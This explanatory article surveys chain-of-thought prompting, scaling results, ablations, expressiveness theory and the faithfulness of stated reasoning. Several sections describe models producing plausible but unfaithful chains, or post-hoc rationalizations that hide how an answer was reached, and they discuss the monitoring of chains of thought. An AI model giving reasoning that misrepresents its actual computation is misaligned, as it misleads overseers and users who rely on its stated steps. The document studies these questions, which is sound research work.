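# Chain-of-Thought Prompting, Self-Consistency and the Faithfulness of Stated Reasoning

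## What a chain of thought is and what it would mean for it to be faithful

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a large language model writes before its final answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) named the technique in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They showed that putting a few worked examples before a question leads a sufficiently large model to write out its own steps, and that its accuracy on arithmetic and commonsense problems then rises, sometimes steeply. Developers have since trained models that write long chains unprompted. A companion method, self-consistency, generates several chains for one question and returns the most common answer.

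In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) observe that people and monitoring programs now inspect chains of thought to learn why a model produced its output. They suspect the practice spread because chains are so accessible and plausible. Wei and colleagues had earlier written, more cautiously, that a chain suggests how a model might have reached its answer, but that fully describing the computation behind the answer remained an open question. Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer.

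### How a language model produces text

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, it predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The text that a user supplies is the prompt. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program picks one and adds it to the text the model uses for its next prediction. Each new token therefore depends on the prompt and on everything the model has written so far, including any intermediate results in a chain of thought. A chain can affect the final answer in this way, but the model can also draw on the prompt directly, and nothing in the procedure forces it to use the chain.

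The model is a network of small units that multiply the numbers they receive by weights and pass on a result. In a transformer, the most widely used design, the units form layers, and every token passes through a stack of them. Training sets the weights, and prompting doesn't change them, even when the prompt contains worked examples (few-shot prompting) from which a model can pick up a task or a format. The numbers the units produce for a particular input are called activations, and these change with every prompt. A reader of the chain sees only the tokens the model outputs, not the weights or activations.

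The program that picks the tokens can do so in more than one way. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same model with the same prompt writes the same text every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, written τ, controls how adventurous the draw is. The model gives each candidate token i a score uᵢ, and the probability of that token is

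pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

Jurafsky and Martin show the effect of temperature on four candidates to follow "So long and thanks for", with scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. At a temperature of 1, the top candidate, "all", has a probability of 0.44. Its probability rises to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding. At a temperature of 10, the four candidates are almost equally likely, with probabilities between 0.23 and 0.27. Because of sampling, one model can produce many different chains for the same question, and sometimes different answers.

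A model can also be led to produce a chain either by prompting, with worked examples or an instruction, or by training. A model trained to do this is called a reasoning model. Jurafsky and Martin count four stages in the making of a current model: prediction of text from the web, training on instructions and responses, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on problems that take several steps and have a clear right answer. The last stage produces a reasoning model. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) also attributes the break with earlier models to training, and counts OpenAI's o1 as the first reasoning model. According to *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 then brought the ability to models whose weights anyone can download, and Qwen3 added a switch that turns the thinking on or off within a single model. Earlier chatbots produced short chains, while a reasoning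 model may, according to *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), use its chain to explore alternatives and verify intermediate steps before it arrives at an answer.

Rewarding a model for right answers favors chains that help it reach them, but does not directly favor chains that describe its computation accurately. A reasoning model's chain can therefore be long and seem careful without being faithful.

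### One question, several chains

Take a fictional drug. The dose is 15 mg per kilogram of body weight every six hours, never more than 4,000 mg a day, and the patient weighs 70 kg. How much should the patient receive in a day? A model that answers directly writes "4,000 mg" and stops. With a chain, the output might read:

> Each dose is 15 × 70 = 1,050 mg. A dose every six hours makes four doses a day, and 4 × 1,050 = 4,200 mg. That is above the daily maximum of 4,000 mg. The answer is 4,000 mg.

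It is easy to leave out the maximum and get 4,200 mg, or to leave out the four doses and get 1,050 mg. If a direct answer is wrong, the reader sees only the number, whereas a chain may show where the error occurred. Wei and colleagues illustrated the gain in accuracy with a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The direct answer is 27, but with the steps written out it is 9, which is correct.

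They also avoided calling the steps an explanation because explanations usually come after the answer. The order matters for faithfulness because a model writes from left to right, so only text that comes before an answer can have helped to produce it.

Readers tend to confuse four properties of a chain of thought, though a chain can have some of them without the others. Its answer may be correct. Its steps may be valid, which *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines as each step being right by the rules of its domain and consistent with the other steps and the conclusion. The chain may be plausible, meaning that it convinces a reader. And it may be faithful. Several combinations of these are possible in the dosing question.

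| Steps in the chain | What produced the answer | Correct answer | Valid steps | Plausible | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 70 = 1,050; 4 × 1,050 = 4,200; reduced to 4,000 | These steps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 15 × 70 = 1,050; 4 × 1,050 = 4,200; reduced to 4,000 | The model copied "4,000 mg a day" from the question | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 15 × 70 = 1,150; 4 × 1,150 = 4,600; reduced to 4,000 | These steps | Yes | No | To a hurried reader | Yes |
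| 15 × 70 = 1,050; 4 × 1,050 = 4,200 | These steps | No | No: the maximum is missing | To a reader who overlooks the maximum | Yes |

The question asks for a daily amount in milligrams, and it contains exactly one such amount. A model could copy that figure because it has the right form, and then write textbook arithmetic that happens to end there. For a 50 kg patient, the right dose is 4 × 750 = 3,000 mg, but a model that copies would still answer 4,000 mg, perhaps with an error in the steps to make them fit. Reasoning written to support an answer that was reached by other means is usually called post-hoc rationalization.

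The chain with the multiplication error has a different fault, which the daily maximum hides from anyone who marks only final answers. Wei and colleagues looked for such cases by reading 50 chains that had led LaMDA 137B, a Google model of the time, to the correct answer on grade-school mathematics problems. They found that 48 were logically and mathematically correct and two had reached the right number by coincidence. This is reassuring about validity, at least for one early model and one sort of problem, but it is not evidence about faithfulness, because the copying model's chain would have passed the same inspection.

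### Defining faithfulness

The most common definition of faithfulness is older than chain-of-thought prompting. It comes from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who were writing in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* about explanations of language-processing models in general, including heat maps that mark the words a model supposedly relied on. They use "plausibility" to mean how convincing an explanation is to people, and "faithfulness" to mean "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". They complained that researchers often conflated the two, and asked evaluators to state which one they were testing.

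The word "faithful" can mislead because it has another use. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that work on hallucination often calls an output faithful when it matches what the user supplied. A chain that used 17 mg per kilogram where the question gives 15 would be unfaithful in that sense, but it could still be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer.

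A chain of thought cannot literally report "the true reasoning process", since no paragraph of text could include every activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept this in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, and define a faithful chain as an idealized causal account that names the factors that mattered and correctly describes how they led to the answer. They break this definition into four criteria. The steps must be causally relevant, so that altering a step can alter the answer. The answer must depend causally on the steps, which rules out a series of logically correct statements unrelated to what drove the conclusion. The chain must be complete, which means it includes every critical factor. If a note in the patient's file saying "4,000 mg as before" influenced the model's answer, a complete chain mentions the note. The reasoning should also be sound, meeting the field's standards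 of correct reasoning.

Barez and colleagues call these criteria jointly necessary, yet they also say that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model can itself reason incorrectly. Nwadike and colleagues make the distinction clearer by treating validity as a separate property, since a trace can reflect exactly what the model relied on and still be wrong. The chain that omits the daily maximum is an example. Because it is faithful, a reader can use it to find the mistake in the model's reasoning.

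*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) explains the causal part by tracing how information reaches the answer. In faithful reasoning, the information that determines the answer travels from the prompt to the chain and from the chain to the answer. In unfaithful reasoning, there is also a direct route from the prompt to the answer. A model may take the direct route even when its chain contains everything needed to work out the answer, as the dosing chain does. Showing faithfulness therefore requires showing that the chain is necessary, meaning that removing or altering it changes the answer.

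Each route may play only a partial role, which is one reason to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg gave another. An explanation approximates a model's process, so it loses information and will diverge from that process on some inputs. A thorough enough search will therefore find a counterexample for every method, and calling them all "not faithful" doesn't help anyone choose between them. Jacovi and Goldberg proposed asking how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, and whether that is enough for its intended use.

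### Why the text alone cannot settle the matter

The copying model and the calculating model write the same words, so close reading cannot tell them apart. They differ in what happened before the words appeared. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) makes this point for short chains in a controlled setting, where an observer cannot tell step-by-step reasoning from an explanation after the fact, even when every step is consistent with the correct solution.

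Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that people should not rate faithfulness at all, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it would not need the explanation. Human ratings measure plausibility instead. For a similar reason, they concluded that evaluators should not compare an explanation with a reference answer written by a human, which records how a person would solve the problem.

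An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, but they would learn nothing about how the model works. Faithfulness can't be inferred from accuracy either. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) compared measured unfaithfulness with the correctness of answers and found no consistently clear association across datasets and models.

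Researchers therefore have to intervene or look inside the model. They can change the question and see whether the answer changes as the chain implies. Hase and Potts build on this idea by asking whether a chain helps an observer predict the model's answers to other questions. From the dosing chain, an observer would predict 3,000 mg for the 50 kg patient, but the copying model would give a different answer. Researchers can also change a step in the chain, though the choice of step matters. Replacing 1,050 with 1,150 should leave the answer at 4,000 mg even in a model that follows its chain closely, because of the daily maximum. Replacing four doses with three should lower it to 3,150 mg, and a model that still answers 4,000 mg is probably not using the chain. Monitorability, a less demanding property, concerns only how well an observer can predict some specified behavior from the chain and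 other outputs.

The distinction matters more where errors do serious harm, because a reader who checks the steps is checking the wrong thing if the steps did not produce the answer. In the dosing question the harm is limited, because valid arithmetic establishes the 4,000 mg figure for this patient however the model got it. Barez and colleagues report a similar defense of chains of thought in diagnosis, where a textbook rationale may help a doctor verify a conclusion that the model reached another way, though they worry that it also invites too much trust. But checking the steps for one patient doesn't show that the model's answer about the next patient will be right, and many serious questions can't be settled by arithmetic. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's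 reasoning. The judge can find every consideration in it sensible and still have no proof that the prediction is right. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

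## Chain-of-thought prompting and what it gains

Chain-of-thought prompting adds reasoning steps to the examples in a few-shot prompt. Ordinarily, each example is a question and its answer. In one that Wei and colleagues used, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two more cans of three balls each, and the answer is 11. The chain-of-thought version puts the steps between the question and the answer: Roger starts with 5 balls, two cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The user's question comes after the last example. The model tends to continue the pattern and write its own steps, followed by "The answer is" and a number.

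A program called a parser then extracts the answer, usually by looking for those closing words. The benchmark score depends only on the extracted answer, not the reasoning steps.

### Prompting without examples

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed the examples. They gave the model the question and began its answer with "Let's think step by step", which the model then continued. Because the prompt had no examples showing how to finish, they prompted the model a second time with the question, the chain it had just written and an opening such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". Their parser took the first number in the reply, so "probably 375 and 376" counted as 375.

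"Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners" tested the effect of adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt, mainly on text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, the phrase raised the model's accuracy from 10.4% to 40.7%. Accuracy was 48.7% with eight worked examples that showed the steps, but only 15.6% with eight examples that didn't, the same as with two.

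Some of the gains in such comparisons come from how the answers are parsed. StrategyQA is a set of yes-or-no questions that take several unstated steps to answer. With one wording of the final prompt, Kojima and colleagues measured 12.7% for direct answers and 54.8% for answers with a chain. With the plainer wording "The answer is", direct answers scored 54.3% and answers with a chain scored 52.3%. A score of 12.7% is far worse than guessing, so the model was probably replying in a form that the parser couldn't use, and the apparent gain of 42 points probably had little to do with reasoning.

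### Scratchpads

The idea of writing out intermediate results is slightly older than the term "chain-of-thought prompting". In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write these results in a "scratchpad". To add 29 and 57, the model worked column by column and noted each carry. The models were trained on sums of up to eight digits, then tested on sums of nine and ten. Models without a scratchpad failed completely on the longer sums, while among those with one, larger models did better.

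Nye and colleagues argued that a model without a scratchpad has to answer after a fixed amount of computation, however hard the problem is. With a scratchpad, it can continue for longer and refer back to results it has already written. But when they trained models on only 374 programming tasks to predict the output of real Python programs, the scratchpad model did worse, getting 5% right compared with 10% for the model that answered directly.

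*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a scratchpad from a chain of thought by how the model uses it. A scratchpad serves as working memory, where the model stores results and reuses them in later steps. The paper also notes that nothing in a scratchpad checks whether one step follows from another. An arithmetic error such as a wrong carry can therefore make all the later steps wrong.

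### The results of 2022

Wei and colleagues' method needed no training. They wrote eight examples by hand and used them for four of their five sets of arithmetic problems. They tested models from five families, all with greedy decoding. The table gives some of the GSM8K scores in percent, with each model's size after its name in millions (M) or billions (B) of weights.

| Model | Answer only | Steps, then answer |
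|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 350M | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 175B | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| LaMDA 8B | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA 137B | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| PaLM 8B | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM 62B | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM 540B | 17.9 | 56.9 |

The previous best was 55%, from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on such problems and paired with a second model that checked its solutions. PaLM 540B passed that with eight examples in its prompt and no training on the task. These scores are old and don't show how well current models do arithmetic.

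The small models did worse with chains than without. They wrote fluent steps that made no sense, and often gave no answer that the parser could read. To see how size helped, the team read 45 wrong chains by PaLM 62B and found 20 misunderstandings of the question, 18 missing steps and 7 other errors. PaLM 540B corrected a substantial part of each group. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the size at which chains start to help keeps falling, partly because developers now train models to write them.

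The gain also depended on how hard the problems were. PaLM 540B scored 94.1% on single-operation problems with or without reasoning steps in the prompt, but on MultiArith, a set of problems that take several operations, the steps raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%. The wording of the examples made less difference in arithmetic than in other tasks. On a task about whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips, LaMDA 137B scored 99.6% with one person's examples, 71.4% with another's, and about 49% without steps.

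### What the ablations rule out

A chain of thought states the calculation, adds tokens before the answer, and may help the model use relevant knowledge. Wei and colleagues tried to separate these effects with ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method to see what it contributed. The scores below, in percent, are for LaMDA 137B. MAWPS is a collection of mostly easier word problems, and "last letters" is the task of joining the last letters of the words in a name, so "Amy Brown" gives "yn".

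| What the model writes | GSM8K | MAWPS | Last letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 43.2 | 5.8 |
| Steps, then answer | 14.3 | 57.9 | 77.5 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 50.1 | not tested |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 41.3 | 7.2 |
| Answer, then steps | 6.1 | 43.6 | 0.0 |

Writing only an equation before the answer did not help on GSM8K, so the benefit of a chain of thought on harder problems cannot come solely from stating the calculation. On MAWPS, the equation gave about half the gain of a full chain. Models seem to have trouble turning a story into an equation in one step. In one problem, a ping-pong player scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25, which takes a quarter of the minutes instead of a quarter of the points. The expression happens to equal 9, the correct total, but LaMDA answered 6. When it wrote out the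 steps, it found 5 points for the second period and added them to the first 4.

The dots test whether extra tokens alone improve answers. LaMDA wrote as many dots as the equation had characters, and its scores stayed close to those for direct answers. So the content of the steps matters, at least for a model like this one. The result may not hold for a model trained to use such filler, because LaMDA had only a few examples in its prompt to learn from.

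Putting the steps after the answer tests whether they merely help the model retrieve relevant knowledge. If they did, the order in the examples shouldn't matter much, but almost all of the gain disappeared. This also bears on faithfulness, because if the gain depended on the steps coming first, LaMDA must have used them for at least some of its answers, though a benchmark average can't show which ones.

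### What the examples need to contain

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested whether the model learns how to reason from the examples. They rewrote the examples so that the reasoning was nonsense. In one of the originals, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The correct steps for finding how many are left are 32 + 42 = 74 and 74 − 35 = 39. The rewritten steps are 42 − 32 = 10, which is how many more chocolates the sister has than Leah, then 10 + 35 = 45 and 45 − 6 = 39. The answer is still right, but the 6 has no basis in the problem.

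On 800 GSM8K problems, text-davinci-002 scored 15.4% without chains of thought, 48.5% when the examples contained valid chains and 39.5% when they contained invalid ones. Wang and colleagues describe this as keeping more than 80% of the performance. Invalid chains produced nearly three quarters of the gain over the score without chains, and valid chains still scored nine points higher. More surprisingly, when the model was shown only invalid chains and still answered correctly, its own steps were almost always valid.

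Other changes lowered the score more. With the steps in the wrong order, it fell to 23.1%. When the examples answered the question about chocolates with steps about the length of someone's hair, using different numbers, it fell to 11.0%, below the score without any chain. Of the 20 chains the team read from the model's output, 15 were about something other than the question. The steps in the examples therefore need to concern the question and come in a sensible order. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model acquired most of its ability to reason in earlier training, and that the examples mainly specify the form of the output. None of the changes made a significant difference to Flan-PaLM, which its developers had trained directly on chains for such tasks.

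A chain's orderly, step-by-step format comes from the prompt, so it is poor evidence of how the model reached its answer. The model also may not adopt the method it is shown. If a hospital put its own dosing procedure into the examples, the model might produce chains in the right layout while relying on what it had learned in training. The experiment doesn't show that the chains were unfaithful, however, because the valid steps the model wrote may well have produced its answers.

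### Where the gain lies

Chain-of-thought prompting gave mixed results on commonsense questions from the start. On CommonsenseQA, it raised PaLM 540B's accuracy from 78.1% to 79.9% but lowered GPT-3 175B's from 79.5% to 73.5%. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three conferences to find where chains help. They found 110 papers that compared chains with direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons in total. Chains raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words or tracking objects, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, accuracy averaged 56.8% with chains and 56.1% without.

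Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets gave similar results. The clearest case is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, where as much as 95% of the gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's response.

To find out why, Sprague and colleagues separated planning a solution from carrying it out. They had models write a plan for each mathematics problem as a short Python program. They then compared having the model state the answer at once, having it work through the program step by step, and running the program on a computer. Having a plan accounted for little of the gain. Working through it helped much more, and running it on a computer did best in most cases. A chain therefore helps mainly with carrying out steps and keeping track of the results, and Sprague and colleagues call it "a poor (but universal) approximation" to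 a proper solver for those tasks.

The gains are therefore largest on problems whose steps a reader can check without trusting the model, such as the dosing question, and smallest on many of the judgment questions for which a reader would most want an explanation.

Chain-of-thought prompting also produced significant gains in 59 of 182 comparisons on knowledge, commonsense and other informal reasoning. Nearly half of these gains were on MMLU and its harder successor, where mathematics questions account for most of the improvement, but 10 of the 14 models also improved on StrategyQA. The tests covered only prompting. Sprague and colleagues expected more from models trained to use intermediate steps, and they point to theoretical results that such steps fundamentally extend what a transformer can compute.

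Chain-of-thought prompting can also lower performance. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* reports this for recognizing images, picking up statistical patterns implicitly, and sorting items by a rule that has exceptions. People also do worse at such tasks when they think out loud.

### What the prompt adds now

In 2022 a model usually answered directly unless the prompt led it to write out steps. By 2024 many models wrote steps by default, so to measure direct answers, Sprague and colleagues had to tell models to answer immediately and then check that the answer came early in the output. The benefit of writing a chain of thought used to be nearly the same as the benefit of asking for one. This is no longer true, because a model that writes steps by default may depend heavily on them while gaining nothing from a prompt that asks for them.

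Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested strong models of the time, including the Qwen2.5 series, on mathematics. Worked examples with steps did not improve on simply asking for step-by-step reasoning, whereas with text-davinci-002 they had raised the GSM8K score by eight points over the same baseline. For the newer models, the examples mainly served to put the output into the expected format, much as Wang and colleagues had suggested.

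Models that specialize in reasoning may not need to be asked to reason step by step. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) gives the example of Mathstral, a mathematics model that wrote a complete and correct solution when given only the problem. The paper calls the benefit of traditional chain-of-thought prompts for such models unclear and warns that a prescribed style or format may limit their performance. Evaluators often still use these prompts on new models, so a published score may partly reflect how well a model handles the prescribed format.

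With a reasoning model, users more often choose how much reasoning to pay for. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models have an effort setting that runs from none to max, and OpenAI bills the reasoning tokens as output. The same source reports that raising the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open model, from 25 to 100 lifted its average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and took about 2.5 times as many output tokens. On AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, an answer grew from 4,600 tokens to 11,400. The user also waits about 2.5 times as long if the model writes at the same speed.

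In 2022, a few sentences of reasoning steps could add almost 40 points. Here, nearly 7,000 more tokens per competition answer came with an average gain of about 9 points, although the problems are much harder and the model was already reasoning at the lower setting. The extra training also doesn't help in every subject. *Exstill* cites work in which models trained to reason on general tasks got worse at financial problems.

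## Why writing out steps lets a model compute more

A transformer has a fixed number of layers and produces each token in one pass through them. Within a pass, each layer can use only what the layer below has computed, so the number of layers limits serial depth, which is how many steps can run in sequence when each needs the result of the one before. A longer prompt gives the layers more to process in parallel, but it doesn't add a layer. A model that answers immediately has to compute the answer within the serial depth of a single pass. When it writes a token first, that token becomes input to the next pass, which can start from the result the token records.

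### A ball under five cups

Suppose five cups stand in places 1 to 5, with a ball under the cup in place 2. Someone repeatedly picks two places and swaps the cups in them. The bottom row shows where the ball is after each swap.

| Places swapped | 2 and 5 | 1 and 3 | 4 and 5 | 1 and 4 | 3 and 5 | 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the ball | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The third swap moves the ball only because the first swap put it in place 5. A model that writes out the bottom row can produce each entry from just the ball's previous place and the next swap, so the thousandth entry is no harder to produce than the first.

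A model that answers directly has to process the whole list of swaps in one pass. It can merge neighboring swaps into one rearrangement without knowing where the ball is, then merge the results again. Six swaps take three rounds of merging, and a thousand take ten. For a long list, this takes far fewer steps than following the swaps one by one, but the number of rounds still grows with the list, while the number of layers stays the same.

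*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how many rearrangements small transformers can combine. Each item in the input was one of 60 rearrangements of five objects, and the model had to name the combined result. Without a chain, a model with two layers could follow about 8 rearrangements, one with four layers about 30, and one with eight layers about 110. These figures are well above the number of layers, presumably because of merging. The training data gave these models the running result at every position, so a lack of guidance doesn't explain the limits. Four-layer models that wrote the running results as a chain solved every length tested, up to 128.

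A task can be long without being serial. In Wei and colleagues' coin task, the answer depends only on how many times the coin turns over, which a model can count in a single pass. On a similar counting task with 128 items, He and colleagues' models needed no chain of thought.

### What the theorems establish

Theorists treat one pass as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates, whose depth stays constant while its width grows with the input. The problems such circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside this class. The problem of combining a sequence of rearrangements of five objects is almost certainly outside it. This is unproven but follows from the widely held conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class whose circuits can get slowly deeper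 as the input gets longer.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that how much a chain adds to what a model can compute depends on the chain's length. The table gives the paper's results for an input of n tokens.

| Length of the chain | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| No chain | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n tokens | At most slightly more |
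| About n tokens | Any process with a fixed number of states, such as the cups |
| About n² tokens | Whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems a conventional computer can solve in a time that grows as a power of n |

For an input of a thousand tokens, a chain of log n steps is about ten steps long. Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete problem that such a short chain would help with.

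The proofs of limits on what transformers can do assume that the numbers inside the model have only about as many digits as it takes to record a position in the text. Claims that a particular problem is out of reach also depend on unproved conjectures like the one about TC⁰. The proofs that a chain of a given length is enough also make assumptions about the architecture. They assume an idealized form of attention, the mechanism by which one token draws on others, that averages evenly over the tokens it selects and ignores the rest. They also assume that a token cannot attend to itself and that the operation that rescales activations between layers is slightly more general than the standard one.

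Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, applied the same kind of analysis to school mathematics. Under the same assumptions about precision and TC⁰, they proved that no transformer of fixed depth can directly answer arithmetic expressions or systems of linear equations of every length, unless its size grows faster than any power of the input length. Yet a transformer of constant size, with five layers for arithmetic and four for equations, can write out the solution. For arithmetic, the chain copies the expression again and again, with one operation carried out each time:

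> 2 × (3 + 4) − 5 = 2 × 7 − 5 = 14 − 5 = 9

Answering directly is hard because the model can do little of the calculation in parallel, not because there is too much of it. Feng and colleagues say that the transformer's "effective depth" grows in proportion to the length of the chain, because the model feeds each output back into its input. To simplify the proofs, they used arithmetic modulo a prime, which has finitely many numbers, so each can be a single token.

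In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) assumed that the model rounds every result to a fixed number of digits, as real hardware does. They proved that a transformer that writes out T tokens can compute anything a circuit with T gates can, because each token can record the output of one gate. Their theorem allows a different transformer for each input length, so it is weaker than a claim about one model that handles every length.

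They also trained small transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects. Models that wrote out the intermediate results learned the task well. Without a chain, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing among five options, even when the training data supplied the intermediate results as extra targets. The chain's benefit therefore cannot come only from the extra information it provides in training.

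A proof that a transformer can solve a problem shows that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them. A shallow circuit could perfectly solve one task studied by He and colleagues, but their models without a chain were right only one time in four at length 128. The impossibility results do apply to trained models that meet the assumptions, but only beyond some input length that the proofs don't specify. A hospital therefore can't use them to determine whether a particular model can answer a particular question without its chain.

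### Computation and decoration

If a model reliably solves a task that needs more serial depth than one pass has, its chain of thought must have carried part of the computation. He et al. prove a version of this for every transformer, regardless of training. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy any constant-depth circuit can reach, and show that a model cannot exceed it once the content of its chain is removed. On long inputs in the task with 60 rearrangements, the ceiling is one in 60, the same as guessing.

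If a task fits into one pass, the model can answer without using the chain it writes, though it may still use it. The dosing question takes only two multiplications and a comparison, so a large model can probably answer it in one pass. Emmons and colleagues (2025) distinguish chains that serve as computation from those that serve as rationalization. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, cite them for the observation that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

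Du and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this, but not conclusive. They had the model continue 50 times from each step of a chain and counted how often it reached the chain's original final answer. They called a step consequential if it clearly changed that share by more than ten percentage points. In small Qwen3 models with thinking mode off, almost all chains for AIME competition problems contained at least one consequential step, while fewer chains did for the easier GSM8K and MATH500 problems.

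Some chains without a consequential step may be unnecessary, but the model may need others to reach its answer. For example, a model that tracks the cups perfectly would reach the right answer from every point in its chain, so no step would change the share of right answers. Yet the model couldn't follow a long list without writing out the steps.

A model may need to write out a chain of thought and still leave out some of the steps it computes. A four-layer model can follow about 30 rearrangements in one pass, so in principle it could write down only every tenth result and compute the rest unseen. Small models trained by He and colleagues didn't manage this. Their accuracy stayed at chance whenever the chains in the training data left out some of the running results. That is probably a failure of training, since the architecture can combine several rearrangements at once.

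### Computing with dots

Wei and colleagues saw no benefit when LaMDA wrote dots in place of reasoning steps. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed that a transformer can learn to use such dots. They gave a small model a list of digit groups and asked whether the digits of any three groups add up to a multiple of 10 in every column. For 75, 22 and 13, the answer is yes, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10.

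The task takes many comparisons, but they don't depend on one another. Each dot gives the model another position at which to compute. At each dot, one layer can add up a different pair of groups, and the next can look for a third group that completes the sum. At the final token, the model can check whether there was a match at any dot. With 12 groups of three digits, the model scored 100% with dots. The version without dots scored 66%, which is close to guessing, even though it trained for five times as many steps.

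The model learned to use the dots only with help from written chains in half of its training examples. These chains listed the sums of pairs, which showed the model a method that works in parallel. When Pfau and colleagues trained models on dots alone, the dots did not improve performance. Models also failed to use the dots in eight of nine runs after training on chains in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as they do in most human reasoning.

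More recent large models need no such training. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, put filler such as dots or counting sequences between the question and the answer. On short systems of equations, the filler raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, an open model, from 31% to 61%, and that of Kimi K2 from 18% to 36%. The gain was much smaller when DeepSeek V3 had to recall two facts and add them, from 21% to 24%, and another large model, Qwen 3 480B, gained nothing on addition.

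Filler adds positions to a pass but doesn't make it deeper, because the model doesn't choose the dots and so can't use them to feed a result back into the first layer. Pfau and colleagues point out that a transformer with filler still can't solve problems outside TC⁰ if the amount of filler grows at most polynomially with input length. Dots would therefore not help with a long enough list of cup swaps. Brauer and colleagues' readings of the activations agree with this. On the equations, the computation across the dots looked like the model's usual single pass spread over more positions, and not like the computation it does when it writes the steps.

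Pfau and colleagues note that any text before the answer, not just dots, could give a model the same room for extra computation, including a repetition of the question. A fluent chain might therefore improve an answer while its sentences describe something unrelated to the computation. If the extra computation alone could have produced a gain in accuracy, the gain doesn't show that the content of the chain helped.

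### A chain as stored state

Even when a model needs the content of its chain, it may not use the words as a reader would. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) compare a model to someone who must solve a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds. Between memory losses, the person can read the board and add one word. It would be sensible to write down results without the workings, perhaps in private abbreviations, and an onlooker could easily misread the board. Levy and colleagues therefore regard a chain as stored state, which exists to let the next computation continue and need not describe the previous one.

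Their example uses the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can compute each number from all the earlier ones:

42 = 1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1

The list contains everything the program needs to continue, but it doesn't show this rule. A different program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one back. Its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and it would still give the right answer after a final subtraction. Similarly, a model could always write the place after the ball's actual one, with 1 following 5. Its chain would be 1, 1, 5, 2, 2, 4, and every entry would look wrong, but the model would still need them.

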